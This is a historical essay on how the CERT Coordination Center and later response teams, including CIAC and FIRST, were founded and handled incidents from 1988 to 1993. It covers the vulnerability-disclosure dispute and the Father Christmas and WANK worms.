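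The larger plan moved slowly. On 12 December, six days after DARPA had announced its center, the Deputy Secretary's office was still asking for someone to review the draft release. On 20 December the Secretary of Defense, Frank Carlucci, asked for the personal support of the Secretary of Commerce, whose department included NIST, in a letter. He said he had told the NSA to have its center ready to work with NIST on the coordination center quickly. In a companion letter, he asked the Attorney General for help with investigative and legal guidelines.

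### The choice of Carnegie Mellon

More than 25 years later, Claims Journal reported that Fields had run into Larry Druffel, then head of the Software Engineering Institute, on 14 November 1988, and that the two agreed to start the team in Pittsburgh. A 2014 version of CERT's web page *Taking a Comprehensive Approach to Cyber Security* describes the program as beginning with "a simple handshake". Communications of the ACM also gives 14 November as the team's start date.

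No paper from 1988 describes the conversation, and neither article quotes Fields or Druffel. Both articles quote Scherlis and Richard Pethia, the center's first director, so the matching dates may come from the same people. Still, the date is plausible. Fields was a member of the review team that met that day, the members approved a summary four days later, and the version that reached Carlucci's office already describes the institute as working on a prototype. GAO, which interviewed DARPA officials within months, wrote that the center was created in mid-November. It is also unsurprising that the two men met, since DARPA sponsored Druffel's institute.

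DARPA gave its reasons for choosing the institute in the announcement. The institute was a federally funded research and development center, which works for the government without being a government agency. DARPA (1988) pointed to its close ties with the Defense Department, industry and researchers, which would help it bring together the programmers who responded to an emergency and the users who needed them. The institute's existing job was to move new software methods into defense systems, and DARPA considered computer security mostly a software problem. DARPA probably also saved time by using an institute it already sponsored, although it did not give this as a reason.

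Scherlis later gave a different reason for the center's design, though not for choosing Pittsburgh. He told Communications of the ACM that the center had to be "a safe focal point for collaboration", where institutions could share information they did not want to publish. He and Squires had written about trust and privacy in the week after the attack, so this reason was not just hindsight.

The institute suited that purpose better than the obvious alternatives because it did not certify products, write federal standards or sell an operating system, and it was not an intelligence agency. A university that reported a hole to the NSA's center might reasonably wonder what else the NSA would do with the information. The center's quarrel with Purdue over the listing of the worm would not have reassured many programmers. A vendor had reason to keep quiet about holes in its own products while it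 prepared repairs.

But the institute was hardly independent of the Pentagon. The Air Force managed its contract, and DARPA announced that responses to particular emergencies would follow DARPA's policies. Researchers may have accepted this more readily because DARPA had paid for much of the network and much of their own work. DARPA also had a personal connection to Carnegie Mellon through Scherlis, who had worked there before he joined the agency and later went back. None of the accounts credits him with choosing the university, but it was not chosen through an open comparison of possible hosts.

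### The announcement of 6 December

The new organization was called the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT. The name covered both the small coordination center in Pittsburgh and the outside experts it could call on. According to the official questions and answers, the team would have more than 100 experts around the country, who would do their normal jobs until an emergency required them. The institute had a staff in place, but DARPA was still "in the very early stages" of recruiting the experts. An editor of the hacker magazine Phrack, who wrote that he considered anything the government ran bad news, later reprinted the questions and answers along with the release (Phreak_Accident, in *Phrack World News*).

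The experts resemble the Associates in the November memo, but without fixed terms or annual selection. DARPA gave much the same reason for relying on them as had been given at the post-mortem meeting, that no single organization could keep enough expertise for every kind of computer and network. The idea had also been tested again since the meeting, when intruders broke into computers on the Internet on 27 and 28 November. DARPA said that the programmers who had stopped the worm had helped again.

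The Pentagon's team wanted one national center with Pittsburgh as its prototype, according to the summary that had reached Carlucci's office the day before. DARPA's plans were different. In the answers that Phreak_Accident reprinted, officials expected each major computer community to decide whether to set up its own CERT, with expertise in its own systems. DARPA's CERT would serve researchers and have expertise in Berkeley Unix. The NSA's center and NIST would help the other teams get started and would coordinate among them.

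Communications of the ACM reports that the founders had always expected CERT to be one of many teams. Scherlis told the magazine that the concept was about scalability "at the very beginning", and that nobody would have trusted a single team enough. The announcement supports his account as of December, but in the memo of 8 November the Action Team was to be a single national body that would focus on the Internet first. DARPA seems to have moved from one team to many in the following four weeks.

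The magazine also describes the Action Team as having staff around the clock. Scherlis and Squires did not ask for that in their memo, and the requirement came from the Pentagon's team. The designs compare as follows with what existed by June 1989:

| | Meeting of 8 November | Scherlis and Squires | Pentagon review | CERT/CC by June 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who would run it | NIST and the NSA | No host named; senior officials at the top | The NSA's center and NIST, with DARPA's help | Software Engineering Institute, with DARPA's money |
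| Whom it would serve | Government and perhaps private networks | The Internet at first | The nation, mainly unclassified systems | Research users of the Internet |
| Staff | 24-hour service, by beeper if necessary | A small core staff | On duty 24 hours a day | Five people |
| Outside experts | A response team arranged in advance | Associates serving limited terms | Contacts in industry and universities | More than 100 specialists on call |
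| If the network failed | Recorded messages by telephone | A second computer with dial-up access | Emergency communications of some kind | Separate backup systems at NIST and the NSA's center |
| The press | One government contact | Not discussed | The center as the only contact | No press contact |

Pethia told Claims Journal that the first emergency call came on the night of the announcement, from a federal laboratory on the West Coast where someone was breaking into the computers. The work took ten days.

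### What became of the national center

GAO interviewed agencies, vendors and sites, mostly between November 1988 and March 1989. Its June 1989 report lists what agencies had done since the worm. DARPA had its center in Pittsburgh, and the Department of Energy had begun setting one up at Livermore in February. NIST was holding meetings between agencies to develop a model that each could use for its own center. It had also set up a computer that could store information about problems and repairs and carry messages if the Internet's mail failed, and the NSA's center was providing a similar backup. The list does not include a national center run by the NSA and NIST.

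The national center probably never opened. GAO's main complaint was that the Internet had no focal point for security, so it would hardly have left out such a center. The plan seems to have given way to separate teams, likely because legal responsibility was divided. DARPA could start work in Pittsburgh on its own authority, while the national center needed two departments to agree. DARPA's announcement had also given NIST and the NSA's center the job of helping other communities build their teams, and NIST was doing that by the spring. The closest later equivalent is US-CERT, a 24-hour operation that the Department of Homeland Security created in 2003. According to Communications of the ACM, the department modeled it on the Pittsburgh center, which did therefore eventually serve as a prototype.

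CERT could make recommendations but had "no authority", in GAO's words. Its officials knew that sites would follow its advice only if they found it credible. They expected to depend on DARPA's money for another three to five years, until the Internet community valued the center enough for somebody else to fund it. DARPA gave GAO a list of CERT's functions that was close to the one in the November memo, but it combined emergencies and rumors under one heading and added the handling of information about vulnerabilities and their repairs.

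Sun published its repairs within five days of the worm, but more than a month after the attack several vendors had reportedly still not supplied patches for sendmail and fingerd. Some sites reportedly stayed off the Internet for almost a month.

GAO also tried to establish what the worm had cost. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network estimated that it had infected between 1,000 and 3,000 computers, well below the usual estimate of 6,000, and had cost between $100,000 and $10 million. The low end of that cost range must be too low, because NASA's Ames Research Center alone put its losses at $72,500 and Livermore put its at $100,000. Most of this was staff time. Livermore had only six infected machines, so checking whether machines were safe must have cost far more than cleaning the infected ones. A trusted source of advice could have saved much of that time, even at sites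 with few infections.

The auditors doubted that existing law was adequate for such cases. No federal statute dealt specifically with viruses, and nobody had yet applied the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to one. The act did not define "access", for example, so it was unclear whether a program that arrived by ordinary electronic mail had entered a computer without authorization. By 23 March 1989, nobody had been indicted over the worm.

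GAO recommended that the President's Science Advisor form a group of the agencies that funded the research networks to set security policy for the whole Internet. The group would have had the policy role that CERT lacked, while CERT and the other teams continued to handle emergencies. GAO thought the group could settle questions that no single site or network could decide for the others, such as how vendors should release repairs. It also wanted the group to coordinate the new response teams so they would not duplicate work. The report became public on 20 July 1989 at a House subcommittee hearing where, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989), a GAO director said that many computers on the Internet were already more secure than before the attack.

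## How the CERT Coordination Center handled reports

Richard Pethia, a program manager at the Software Engineering Institute, took charge of the new center and staffed it with people who already worked at the institute. The first call, from the federal laboratory on the West Coast, came before he had finished staffing it. By the end of the first week, according to Slayton and Clarke, he had found four colleagues who could each work for the center part-time.

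Most of the people who handled reports did not belong to the old boy network, and some had never worked in computer security. Mark Zajicek, who had a degree in electrical engineering and bioengineering, happened to be working for Pethia. He answered the telephone, wrote down what callers told him and passed it to people at the institute who knew the system involved. Georgia Killcrece, Pethia's administrative assistant, heard about this, said "hell, I can do that" and joined. Specialists came later, including Kenneth van Wyk, who had started a mailing list about viruses at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania. Spafford helped recruit him, and he arrived in June 1989.

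In November 1988, managers who knew Keith Bostic had good reason to trust his patch, but a manager who called the CERT Coordination Center in Pittsburgh at three in the morning reached a stranger, who might know less about Unix than the caller did. As Slayton and Clarke put it, the center depended on trust in an institution, and its staff earned that trust largely by following procedures. They had to take down the details correctly, find the right expert and keep the matter confidential. A guide for new response teams from the late 1990s, quoted by Slayton and Clarke, ranks the ability to follow procedures well above technical experience.

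### Reports of break-ins

When a site reported an intruder, the staff first tried to find out how the intruder had got in, because restoring the site's files would not close that route. They then helped the site's manager close it. This seldom required discovering anything new. Bridge's *CERT* (1990), a March article in the institute's own magazine, attributed most incidents to lax password policies and known fixes that sites had not applied.

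The next job was to look for anything the intruder had left behind. Pethia told a Senate subcommittee in 1996 about intruders who replaced a computer's login program with an altered copy. Users could still log in as usual, but the intruders could also log in without appearing in the system's logs. The altered program would let them back in even after the site had repaired the original hole.

Intruders often used one computer to attack the next, so evidence from one site could point to others. The center warned those sites too, and according to Bridge, it sometimes told a site about an intrusion before the site's administrators noticed it.

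The center kept the victim's name confidential when it warned others. Those it warned needed to know the intruder's methods, but could usually act without knowing whose computer he had entered. Pethia told the senators that organizations often refused to discuss attacks because they feared losing their customers' confidence. Confidentiality made it easier for them to call the center, but it also left outsiders with little evidence to judge how well the center handled a case.

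### The telephone line, the contacts and the database

The center's staff monitored the phone and email around the clock, in shifts, while most of the technical experts worked ordinary hours. Someone who called at night could report a problem at once but might have to wait until morning for a full analysis.

The center turned to outsiders for expertise that the institute did not have. DeHart (1989), a member of the staff, invited Unix users to an evening session in Baltimore in June 1989 to discuss "CERT Associates", technical experts who would volunteer to help when problems occurred. DARPA had announced more than 100 such experts six months earlier, but DeHart was still presenting the idea for comment, so the volunteer group was probably looser in its first months than the announcement suggested. By March 1990, according to Bridge, the center consulted associates to judge how serious a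 report was, and the wider CERT system had more than 600 contacts in industry, government and research. These contacts included people the center could telephone about a problem, so the figure is not a count of experts who had agreed to drop their work in an emergency.

DeHart also listed a "secure repository" of information for team members as one of the center's services. An intruder who obtained a list of unrepaired holes could use it against thousands of computers, so the center kept its database of vulnerabilities off the network, which made the information slower to reach.

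### Reports of vulnerabilities

The center could help a site to change a password or a setting by itself, but it usually needed the vendor to repair a flaw in a program. A report of a new vulnerability therefore went through more steps:

1. The staff authenticated the report, since a false one could send hundreds of managers to change a program that had nothing wrong with it.
2. They told the vendor, and kept asking what the vendor was doing about it.
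3. They had the proposed fix reviewed, since even Bostic's first sendmail patch had needed a correction.
4. They agreed the wording of an advisory with the vendor.
5. They published the advisory, with instructions for obtaining and installing the fix.

*CERT can help with security issues* (Holbrook, 1989) described the second step to Unix users that October. Holbrook, who worked at the center, was answering a man who had asked what to do about a hole in a vendor's product. He wrote that the center knew both the engineers who repaired a company's software and the marketing people and managers who decided which repairs to make. A customer who reached only the engineers might persuade them and still get no patch. Holbrook encouraged customers to contact their vendors as well, but warned that the center could not "work miracles", because even a finished fix was hard to distribute.

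The center could not force vendors to work faster. It could publish without the vendor's fix, but it rarely wanted to. Pethia told the Senate in 1996 that, unless there was a major threat, the center would not disclose a vulnerability until somebody had developed a repair or a workaround (a way to avoid the danger without repairing the program).

The center's first advisory, in December 1988, dealt with the hole in FTPD that intruders had been using at Livermore and Mitre. Of the seven it issued in 1989, five concerned flaws in particular programs or systems and two warned of attacks. One of those attacks was the WANK worm, which spread on a different network from the Morris worm. The first advisory of 1990 was about a flaw in Sun's version of sendmail, more than a year after the Morris worm had made that program notorious.

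An advisory could also correct a false alarm. In March 1990 the press reported that a program was breaking into computers across the Internet, and some reports called it a virus. In advisory CA-90:02, the center told sites that it had no firm evidence of such a program and that the reports of a virus were wrong. It could confirm that an intruder kept trying to enter systems through known weaknesses. The useful advice was to check for those weaknesses. No vendor had to write a patch, so the center could skip most of the steps above.

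A manager could now check a rumor against a statement from the center, which received reports from many sites. Nobody could do this during the hoax of May 1988. The center could still have been wrong, since it knew only what sites had told it, and CA-90:02 did not rule out that a program would be found later. The center issued another advisory about a rumored attack before the end of the year.

### The early caseload

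The center published yearly counts of its work. The incident and message counts below come from CERT/CC's *CERT Coordination Center Statistics*, and the advisory counts come from CDRinfo's *CERT/CC Statistics 1988-2004* (2004), a copy of a later edition.

| Year | Incidents reported | Mail messages received | Advisories published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 6 | 539 | 1 |
| 1989 | 132 | 2,867 | 7 |
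| 1990 | 252 | 4,448 | 12 |
| 1991 | 406 | 9,629 | 23 |
| 1992 | 773 | 14,463 | 21 |
| 1993 | 1,334 | 21,267 | 19 |
| 1994 | 2,341 | 29,580 | 15 |
| 1995 | 2,412 | 32,084 | 18 |

The center received reports of between two and three new incidents a week in 1989 and nearly five a week in 1990. In 1989 it also received about 22 messages for every incident, though not all of them concerned incidents. A small staff could manage this, but incidents varied greatly in size. The center counted an attack as one incident whether it affected one site or thousands, and some incidents lasted more than a year. Nobody knows how many people telephoned in those two years, because the center did not start counting calls until 1992.

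The figures measure the center's workload better than they measure crime on the Internet. CERT/CC attributed the growth partly to a larger Internet with more intruders, and partly to greater awareness of security and of the center. When growth almost stopped in 1995, the center gave three likely reasons: newer response teams were taking reports from their own constituencies, sites were handling repeated attacks themselves, and its own staff had become better at recognizing when several reports belonged to the same incident. The last of these would lower the count even if intruders did as much damage as before.

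From 1991 to 1995 the number of incidents rose almost sixfold, while the number of advisories fell from 23 to 18. This alone does not show that the center was hiding anything, because incidents with the same cause, such as weak passwords, did not each need an advisory. The vulnerability figures are harder to explain. CDRinfo's copy gives 171 reported in 1995, and Pethia's quarterly average implies about 140. Either way, the center published roughly one advisory for every eight or nine reports. Some reports must have been duplicates or mistakes, and one advisory could cover several flaws, but users had no way to learn what had happened to the rest.

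### The dispute over secrecy

Some system managers had wanted earlier warnings from the start. Neil Gorsuch ran a mailing list on Unix security. Its first purpose, he explained in *Security mailing list* (1989), was to tell administrators about serious dangers before these became common knowledge. Demand was considerable, with 437 letters waiting in his security mailbox when he wrote. His list was meant for administrators and "other appropriate people", whereas Bugtraq, which Scott Chasin founded in November 1993, was open to anyone, including intruders. README's *From subversives to CEOs* describes Bugtraq as a major node of the full disclosure movement, whose members wanted to publish vulnerability details whether or not the vendor had a fix.

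Bugtraq's subscribers argued about the center at length in the spring of 1994. In *Re: UnixWare*, Der Mouse (1994) complained that it collected valuable reports and then said nothing for months. He argued that vendors often did no work on a hole until the public knew about it, and that they could rely on the center to keep quiet. Once somebody published the details, he said, fixes appeared quickly because many people began to secure their own systems. He asked the center to at least announce immediately that a program had a hole and that vendors were working on it, so that administrators could decide for themselves whether to turn the program off.

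Corey (1994), in *Pro Disclosure*, agreed with der Mouse that the center's advisories were often too vague. An advisory might name the vendors that had patched a program but not explain the flaw, so a site that ran another version descended from the same Berkeley code could not tell whether it was at risk. Another subscriber, who was responsible for a large brokerage's computers, said that the center had refused to give him details and that he had got them from friends and from people he knew at Sun.

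Spafford (1994), in *Re: UnixWare*, took a middle position. He valued a channel that could tell all the vendors without telling intruders, but he thought the center should disclose more than it did. Two days later, Spafford (1994), in *Re: FIRST and CERT*, wrote that its disclosure policy had largely turned it into an organization that helped to "clean up after the fact", and that it had sometimes failed to share information even with other response teams. He also noted that such teams had little money and too much work, usually lacked the source code, and could be sued over bad advice. When the center told a caller that it could not say whether his system was vulnerable, it may not have known.

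The center defended itself by arguing that if it published a flaw without a remedy, intruders would use the information sooner than most administrators could. Pethia told the Senate that intruders formed a well-connected community which quickly shared ways to exploit a hole, while administrators were often overworked and had little time to follow security news. Der Mouse drew the opposite conclusion from how well intruders shared information. He thought that keeping a hole secret would delay them only briefly.

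Both could be right about different holes. Secrecy mainly harms defenders when intruders are already using a hole, but publication creates a new danger when only the person who reported the hole knows about it. Spafford pointed out that a response team could not be sure which case it faced. He also doubted der Mouse's claim about vendors, because he thought few would respond faster to wide disclosure. An expert could use the details to protect his own system, but many administrators had less than a year's experience with Unix and needed a fix that worked without further help.

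In 1989 and 1990, the center had the better case for waiting for vendors before publishing new holes. Most of the incidents it saw came from weak passwords and old holes, so publishing new ones sooner would have prevented few of them. Its caseload may understate the danger, because a site is less likely to notice an attack through a hole that nobody has told it about. By 1996, Pethia was describing intruders who read source code to find new flaws, and waiting for vendors had become more dangerous. In *Announcement*, Cox (1997), a programmer who had worked with the center on Linux, complained that it had known about a flaw in Sun's Solaris for more than a year and had never warned users. Still, as Simmons (1994) had observed on the same list in *Re: Pro Disclosure*, having CERT was better than not having it, and it did a different job from Bugtraq's.

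In October 2000, the center agreed to a deadline for publishing vulnerabilities. Menke (2000), in *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*, reported that it would begin publishing them within that time even if the vendor had no patch, though an active attack or other special circumstances could change the date. Hernan, who led the center's vulnerability team, said the policy was meant to balance the public's need to know with the vendors' need for time. CERT/CC (2000) also promised to keep people who reported vulnerabilities informed of significant changes. The deadline addressed der Mouse's main objection, because a vendor could no longer count on the center to stay silent until a patch was ready.

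According to CDRinfo's copy of the figures, CERT/CC issued three vulnerability notes (shorter notices for less serious flaws) in 1999 and 326 in 2001. It received 2,437 reports in 2001, or about seven or eight for every note. CERT/CC still reserves the right not to publish a report, depending on how serious the flaw is and whether the center can add anything useful.

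## Why one center was not enough, and what the WANK worm showed

In their 1990 paper *Computer Emergency Response*, Richard Pethia and Kenneth van Wyk of the CERT Coordination Center explained that no single team can serve every community of computer users, because the communities have different rules and cultures and their systems differ technically.

Pethia and van Wyk defined two kinds of constituency. A user constituency is a community with common rules and habits, such as the Internet research community, and its members may own different kinds of machines. A technology constituency is everyone who uses the same kind of system, such as IBM mainframe users, regardless of employer.

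In November 1989 the Department of Energy's response team, CIAC (the Computer Incident Advisory Capability), dealt with a flaw in the operating system of Cray supercomputers that could weaken the separation between users with different rights to see information. CIAC put the details in a classified bulletin and sent the department's sites an unclassified version that told readers little more than to ask their own security manager. A team serving universities would have had few people it could send the classified version to.

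But many flaws were the same everywhere. Of the 18 bulletins CIAC had issued by the end of that November, several were about holes in Sun's software, which universities also used. So two teams had to study some of the same problems when experts were scarce. The teams could also contradict one another. On 1 November, CIAC warned its sites about a hole in Sun's program for copying files between computers, and added that organizations outside the department had already sent out "several incorrect workarounds" for it.

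A single computer could also belong to more than one constituency. A Digital VAX at a physics laboratory, for example, was the Department of Energy's responsibility, but its manager might need an expert in Digital's software from elsewhere. If every team may need to talk to every other, the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of teams. The eleven teams that existed by 1990 made 55 pairs.

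### The teams that followed

In the press release of December 1988, DARPA called its center "a prototype for similar operations in other computer communities". According to Slayton and Clarke, the center's charter also described working with future teams that would each serve a different network.

The Department of Energy was the first to follow, setting up CIAC at Livermore on 1 February 1989, less than two months after DARPA's announcement. LLNL says it was chosen for the expertise and leadership its staff showed during the Morris worm. Eugene Schultz became CIAC's first head. In its appendix on the new teams, the National Academies' *Emergency Response Teams* gives his constituency as more than 100,000 computers at over 70 sites, some of them classified.

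The Defense Communications Agency had a similar problem on MILNET, where SRI International's information center for users was not responsible for handling security problems. So after DARPA opened the CERT Coordination Center in Pittsburgh, the agency added a Security Coordination Center at SRI.

| Team | Sponsor | Start | Constituency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC, Pittsburgh | DARPA | December 1988 | Research users of the Internet |
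| SPAN Security Team | NASA | At work by December 1988 | NASA's network for space and Earth science |
| CIAC, Livermore | Department of Energy | 1 February 1989 | The department's offices, laboratories and contractors |
| Security Coordination Center, SRI | Defense Communications Agency | By October 1989 | The unclassified Defense Data Network |

Other military organizations also formed teams, and by 1990 nine of the eleven teams belonged to the US government. An agency had a budget and knew who its users were. One of CIAC's bulletins that October ends with the names of more than 100 recipients, at places ranging from Los Alamos to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. The center in Pittsburgh had no such list for the Internet, where any campus could connect more computers without telling the center.

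The new teams did not all offer the same service. The National Academies' appendix lists SRI's center, the DDN Security Coordination Center, among the teams available 24 hours a day, but the center's 1989 bulletin, *W.COM ("WANK") Worm on SPAN Network*, gives its telephone hours as 7 am to 5 pm Pacific time. The center was the second Defense Department team, and it depended on the first for part of its work. The bulletin referred technical questions and infected sites to Pittsburgh, where somebody answered at night.

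### The workshop of July and August 1989

CERT/CC, with NIST's help, held the first in a series of invitational workshops on incident response in July and August 1989. Seventy-nine people registered. Slayton and Clarke say they included people from large companies such as IBM and AT&T, young security firms such as Trusted Information Systems, research organizations, and military, intelligence and law enforcement agencies.

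This group was broader than the one at the post-mortem meeting of November 1988. IBM's presence was especially important because its mainframe users were the standard example of a community that an Internet team could not serve. According to the National Academies, the center held workshops to involve its constituents in defining its role and to let them share information about the problems they saw. Attendees were therefore already discussing how to divide the work when no worm was loose.

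Few of them came from abroad. Some Canadian officials attended from the beginning, but the first French participants came in 1990 and the first British ones in 1991. The attacks were already more international than the attendance. Stoll had traced his intruder to Germany, and a worm from Switzerland had reached thousands of computers the previous Christmas.

### The Christmas worm of 1988

That worm spread over networks outside the center's constituency. Many physicists and space scientists used DECnet, Digital's own network protocols, instead of the Internet protocols. NASA's Space Physics Analysis Network, or SPAN, used DECnet to connect over 2,800 computers, most of them VAX machines running Digital's VMS operating system. HEPnet did the same for high-energy physicists. These and other DECnet networks shared one set of addresses, so a user on any of them could reach about 12,000 computers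 worldwide. Green and Sisson (1989) pointed out in *The "Father Christmas Worm"* that the connections made one network's security problem "everyone's concern".

Somebody released the worm from a computer at a Swiss university on 22 December 1988, at 4:52 pm Eastern time. It picked addresses at random, copied itself to each computer that answered, and tried to start the copy. It could do this through TASK 0, a VMS feature that let a computer accept commands from another. The worm also tried an account called DECNET with the password DECNET. On Christmas Eve it was to send a greeting from Father Christmas to every user of each computer where it was running.

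John McMahon, who managed a SPAN computer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland, noticed the worm about ten minutes after its release. About 6,000 computers received a copy, but only 79 are known to have run it. Green and Sisson give much of the credit to sites that had followed SPAN's security guidelines and disabled TASK 0. Other sites could disable it without new software, so staff at SPAN, HEPnet, the Defense Communications Agency and the San Diego Supercomputer Center sent out instructions on their own initiative. The instructions were simple and mostly sound, and the worm had almost stopped by the end of the next day.

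This response also shared some weaknesses with the one to the Morris worm the previous November. NASA staff in California emailed a warning to the Swiss computer, but it was early morning there and nobody was on duty to read it. About four hours later, a scheduled upgrade took down the university's line to the rest of the network and happened to cut the worm off. Meanwhile, an unknown person sent the worm's code to everyone on VIRUS-L, van Wyk's mailing list.

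When SPAN's security team checked the 79 computers several days later, more than three-quarters still had TASK 0 open. Their managers had kept the feature because it made sharing printers and other equipment within a site easy. The team then offered them alternatives to deleting it. By June 1989, well before the next worm, the main DECnet networks had also named their key security people and begun to work out who was responsible for what.

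### The WANK worm of October 1989

On 16 October 1989, SPAN's network control told CERT/CC that another worm was attacking its VMS computers. On machines where it had enough privileges, the worm replaced the system's welcome message with a banner for "Worms Against Nuclear Killers", or WANK. Slayton and Clarke report that people suspected it came from Australia.

WANK entered through many of the same security holes as the Christmas worm. It copied itself through the default DECnet account, which let people use a machine anonymously, and started the copy through TASK 0. It also looked for accounts with no password or a password that matched the account name. Once inside, it changed the default account's password and mailed the new one to an account on SPAN. It then picked other computers at random, rang their users with a chat program, and tried to break in.

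Removing the worm did not make a computer safe, because WANK had added lines to command files, the scripts that users and managers ran every day. If someone with a system manager's privileges ran one of these files, the new lines reopened an account called FIELD and gave it full privileges and a password that the worm's author knew. Kevin Oberman, an engineer at Livermore, called WANK "a mean bug to kill" for this reason. He also advised managers to check every account's password.

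Oberman also found a way to block WANK. A new copy quit if it found a process whose name began with "NETW_", so he wrote a short program that did nothing except run under such a name. Unlike the Morris worm, WANK made no exceptions to its check, so the program could stop every new copy of that version. But a version that looked for a different name could get past the block, and one soon appeared.

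By 20 October, WANK had infected about 60 to 70 systems and its spread seemed to be slowing, according to CIAC's *Tools available to check the spread of the "WANK" Worm* (1989). Ten days later, CIAC's *Information about a new version of the "WANK" worm* (1989) described a version whose process was named OILZ. It changed the password of every account it entered and had already attacked more than 60 sites. Both outbreaks were much smaller than that of the Morris worm. WANK attacked many more computers than it infected. Ron Tencati, SPAN's security manager, explained that a computer was immune if its manager had protected TASK 0 and the default account and had allowed no password that matched a user's name.

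### Separate analyses of one worm

Several groups took WANK apart at the same time. Oberman worked at Livermore and McMahon at Goddard, and CERT/CC and Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, analyzed it too. Slayton and Clarke, who draw on Longstaff and Schultz (1993), in *Beyond preliminary analysis of the WANK and OILZ worms*, report that analysts at different sites made small errors, and that these errors hid the fact that they were all looking at the same worm. The bulletins from that week show how this could happen:

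| Early report | Later finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The worm deletes users' files | It changed the login procedure so that it only appeared to delete them | The Defense Data Network cut MILNET off from the Internet |
| It mails passwords to an account called GEMTOP | The account was called GEMPAK | Two reports of one worm could look like reports of two |
| It creates a file called W.COM | Its files had names such as C12345.COM | A defense that relied on the name W.COM did not work |

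The wrong account name was the smallest of these errors, but it could mislead an expert. Oberman wrote on 16 October that the worm sent its mail to GEMTOP and that some versions might use a different address. An analyst at another site who found GEMPAK in his copy could reasonably conclude that he had a different version. CIAC corrected the name on 20 October. SRI's bulletin of 18 October and CERT's advisory both reprint Oberman's analysis, but the bulletin has GEMTOP and the archived copy of the advisory (CERT, 1989) has GEMPAK. CERT/CC may have corrected the name before it published the advisory or later.

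The confusion over W.COM affected the defense, because some managers were creating a blank file with that name and the highest version number VMS allowed, so that the worm could not write its own. The MIT team had found a similar trick effective against the Morris worm. McMahon concluded that reports of a file called W.COM were mistaken and that the blank file would not stop WANK. CIAC printed his conclusion on 20 October, but the same notice later gave instructions from Tencati that listed W.COM among the worm's files, so a manager who read all of it would not have known whom to believe.

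Some of the disagreement may have come from real differences between copies of the worm. McMahon compared copies from different sites and found signs of three different starting versions, and the worm also changed its own code as it spread. Two analysts who disagreed could therefore both have been right, but they could find out only by comparing their copies.

The false report of deleted files did the most harm. It probably came from users who saw a stream of deletion messages when they logged in. Oberman explained on the first afternoon that the messages were fake and the worm deleted nothing, but the managers of the Defense Data Network had acted on the first reports and closed the mail bridges between MILNET and the rest of the Internet. They planned to reopen them by 5 pm on 17 October. The closure was unnecessary this time, since according to the DDN Security Coordination Center, WANK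 could spread only over DECnet and had never put networks that used the Internet protocols at risk.

The teams did share some of what they knew. Oberman wrote his analysis at 3:30 pm Pacific time on 16 October, and CIAC sent it out that evening. CERT's *"WANK" Worm On SPAN Network* (1989), dated 17 October, also carried it, and SRI's center reprinted it on 18 October with his permission. This helped CERT, whose expertise was in Berkeley Unix. It also supports Pethia and van Wyk's point about technology, because the person who could explain a VMS worm fastest worked for a laboratory that used VMS. But when three teams republish one man's hurried work, they also repeat any mistakes in it, and readers may take the copies for independent confirmation.

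Longstaff and Schultz, who had both worked at CIAC during the outbreak, thought that responders could have acted faster if they had been able to share information "among trusted individuals". The restriction made practical sense because many copies of WANK were already circulating by mail, and CERT/CC warned that anyone with a copy could relaunch it on any DECnet network. An open list like VIRUS-L would have spread the code to more people.

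It is hard to judge how much faster the response would have been with better contact between the teams. CIAC had working tools within four days of the first report. Better contact could have prevented the closure of MILNET and the advice about W.COM, but it would not have closed the security holes. SPAN had told its managers about TASK 0 before the Christmas worm and again afterwards, but some had still left it open.

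### Whether WANK was the turning point

FIRST's own history says that response teams formed it in 1990 in response to the WANK worm. By that account, the number of teams had grown after 1988, but differences of language, time zone and standards made it hard for them to work together, and the worm "highlighted the need for better communication and coordination". The summary of a 1991 paper from Livermore, *The computer emergency response team system (CERT-System)*, also places the founding after the WANK and OILZ worms, but does not call them the cause.

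The plan for many teams came before the WANK worm, so the worm cannot have given the founders the idea. DARPA had announced the plan ten months earlier, the Department of Energy had acted on it in February, and 79 people had discussed incident response at the summer workshop. Pethia told the Senate in 1996 that FIRST grew out of an initiative by DARPA and NIST to link teams that served particular constituencies. FIRST's own list of events begins in 1989, before the organization had a name or any members, probably with that summer's workshop.

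Language differences also fit a later period better than 1989. The teams that published notices about WANK were all American and wrote in English. They had trouble because they worked for different agencies and analyzed different copies of the worm, a problem that can arise even among people in the same building. FIRST wrote its history after becoming an international body, and may have attributed some of its later difficulties to 1989.

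But in its December press release, DARPA did not propose what FIRST became, a standing agreement among the teams to share what they knew during an attack. Before October 1989, the case for such an agreement rested mostly on the Morris worm, which had struck when there were no teams to coordinate. WANK was an early case in which several new teams handled the same attack at once, and each saw another team's mistake reach its own users. It probably made the 1990 agreement easier to reach, but it was a minor emergency. The National Academies' 1991 appendix does not mention WANK and concludes that none of the teams had yet faced anything on the scale of the Morris worm.

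## How the CERT-System became FIRST, 1990 to 1993

At CERT/CC and NIST's second workshop on incident response, in June 1990, a panel of four discussed how to link the teams permanently. According to a 2003 history of response teams from the Software Engineering Institute, Dennis Steinauer spoke for NIST and Pethia for CERT/CC, Ronald Hysert gave a Canadian view, and Christopher Harvey, from the French part of SPAN, described the development of teams in Europe. This and other discussions produced two goals, to share information and to help one another during attacks. In November 1990, eleven teams formed the CERT-System, the association now called FIRST.

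### The date of the founding

FIRST gives 1990 as the year of its founding and traces the idea back to 1989. But the documents from its early years carry several dates and two names:

| Date | Event | Name in use |
|---|---|---|
| November 1990 | Eleven teams come together while their charter is still under review | CERT-System |
| October 1991 | A Livermore paper reports that eleven teams have signed a charter | CERT-System |
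| November 1991 | A NIST guide describes the association's committee and secretariat | FIRST |
| 11 September 1992 | The association's Operational Framework appears | FIRST |
| 19 March 1993 | NIST announces the association to the press | FIRST |

The teams were cooperating before they had finished their rules. On 14 November 1990, Pethia and van Wyk wrote in *Computer Emergency Response* that eleven groups were already taking part and that the members were still reviewing and approving a charter and by-laws. The text under review was probably the 1990 "CERT System Operational Framework" that Wack (1991) cites in *Establishing a Computer Security Incident Response Capability (CSIRC)*, NIST's guide for new teams. The Livermore paper, *The computer emergency response team system (CERT-System)*, says that representatives of eleven teams had signed, but nobody seems to have recorded the date.

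The new name was in use by November 1991, slightly before the usual date for the change, 1992, which Slayton and Clarke give. Wack's guide of that month has an appendix on the "Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST)", although the Livermore paper had used the old name a month earlier. The new name probably came into use gradually, and the rules of September 1992 confirmed it.

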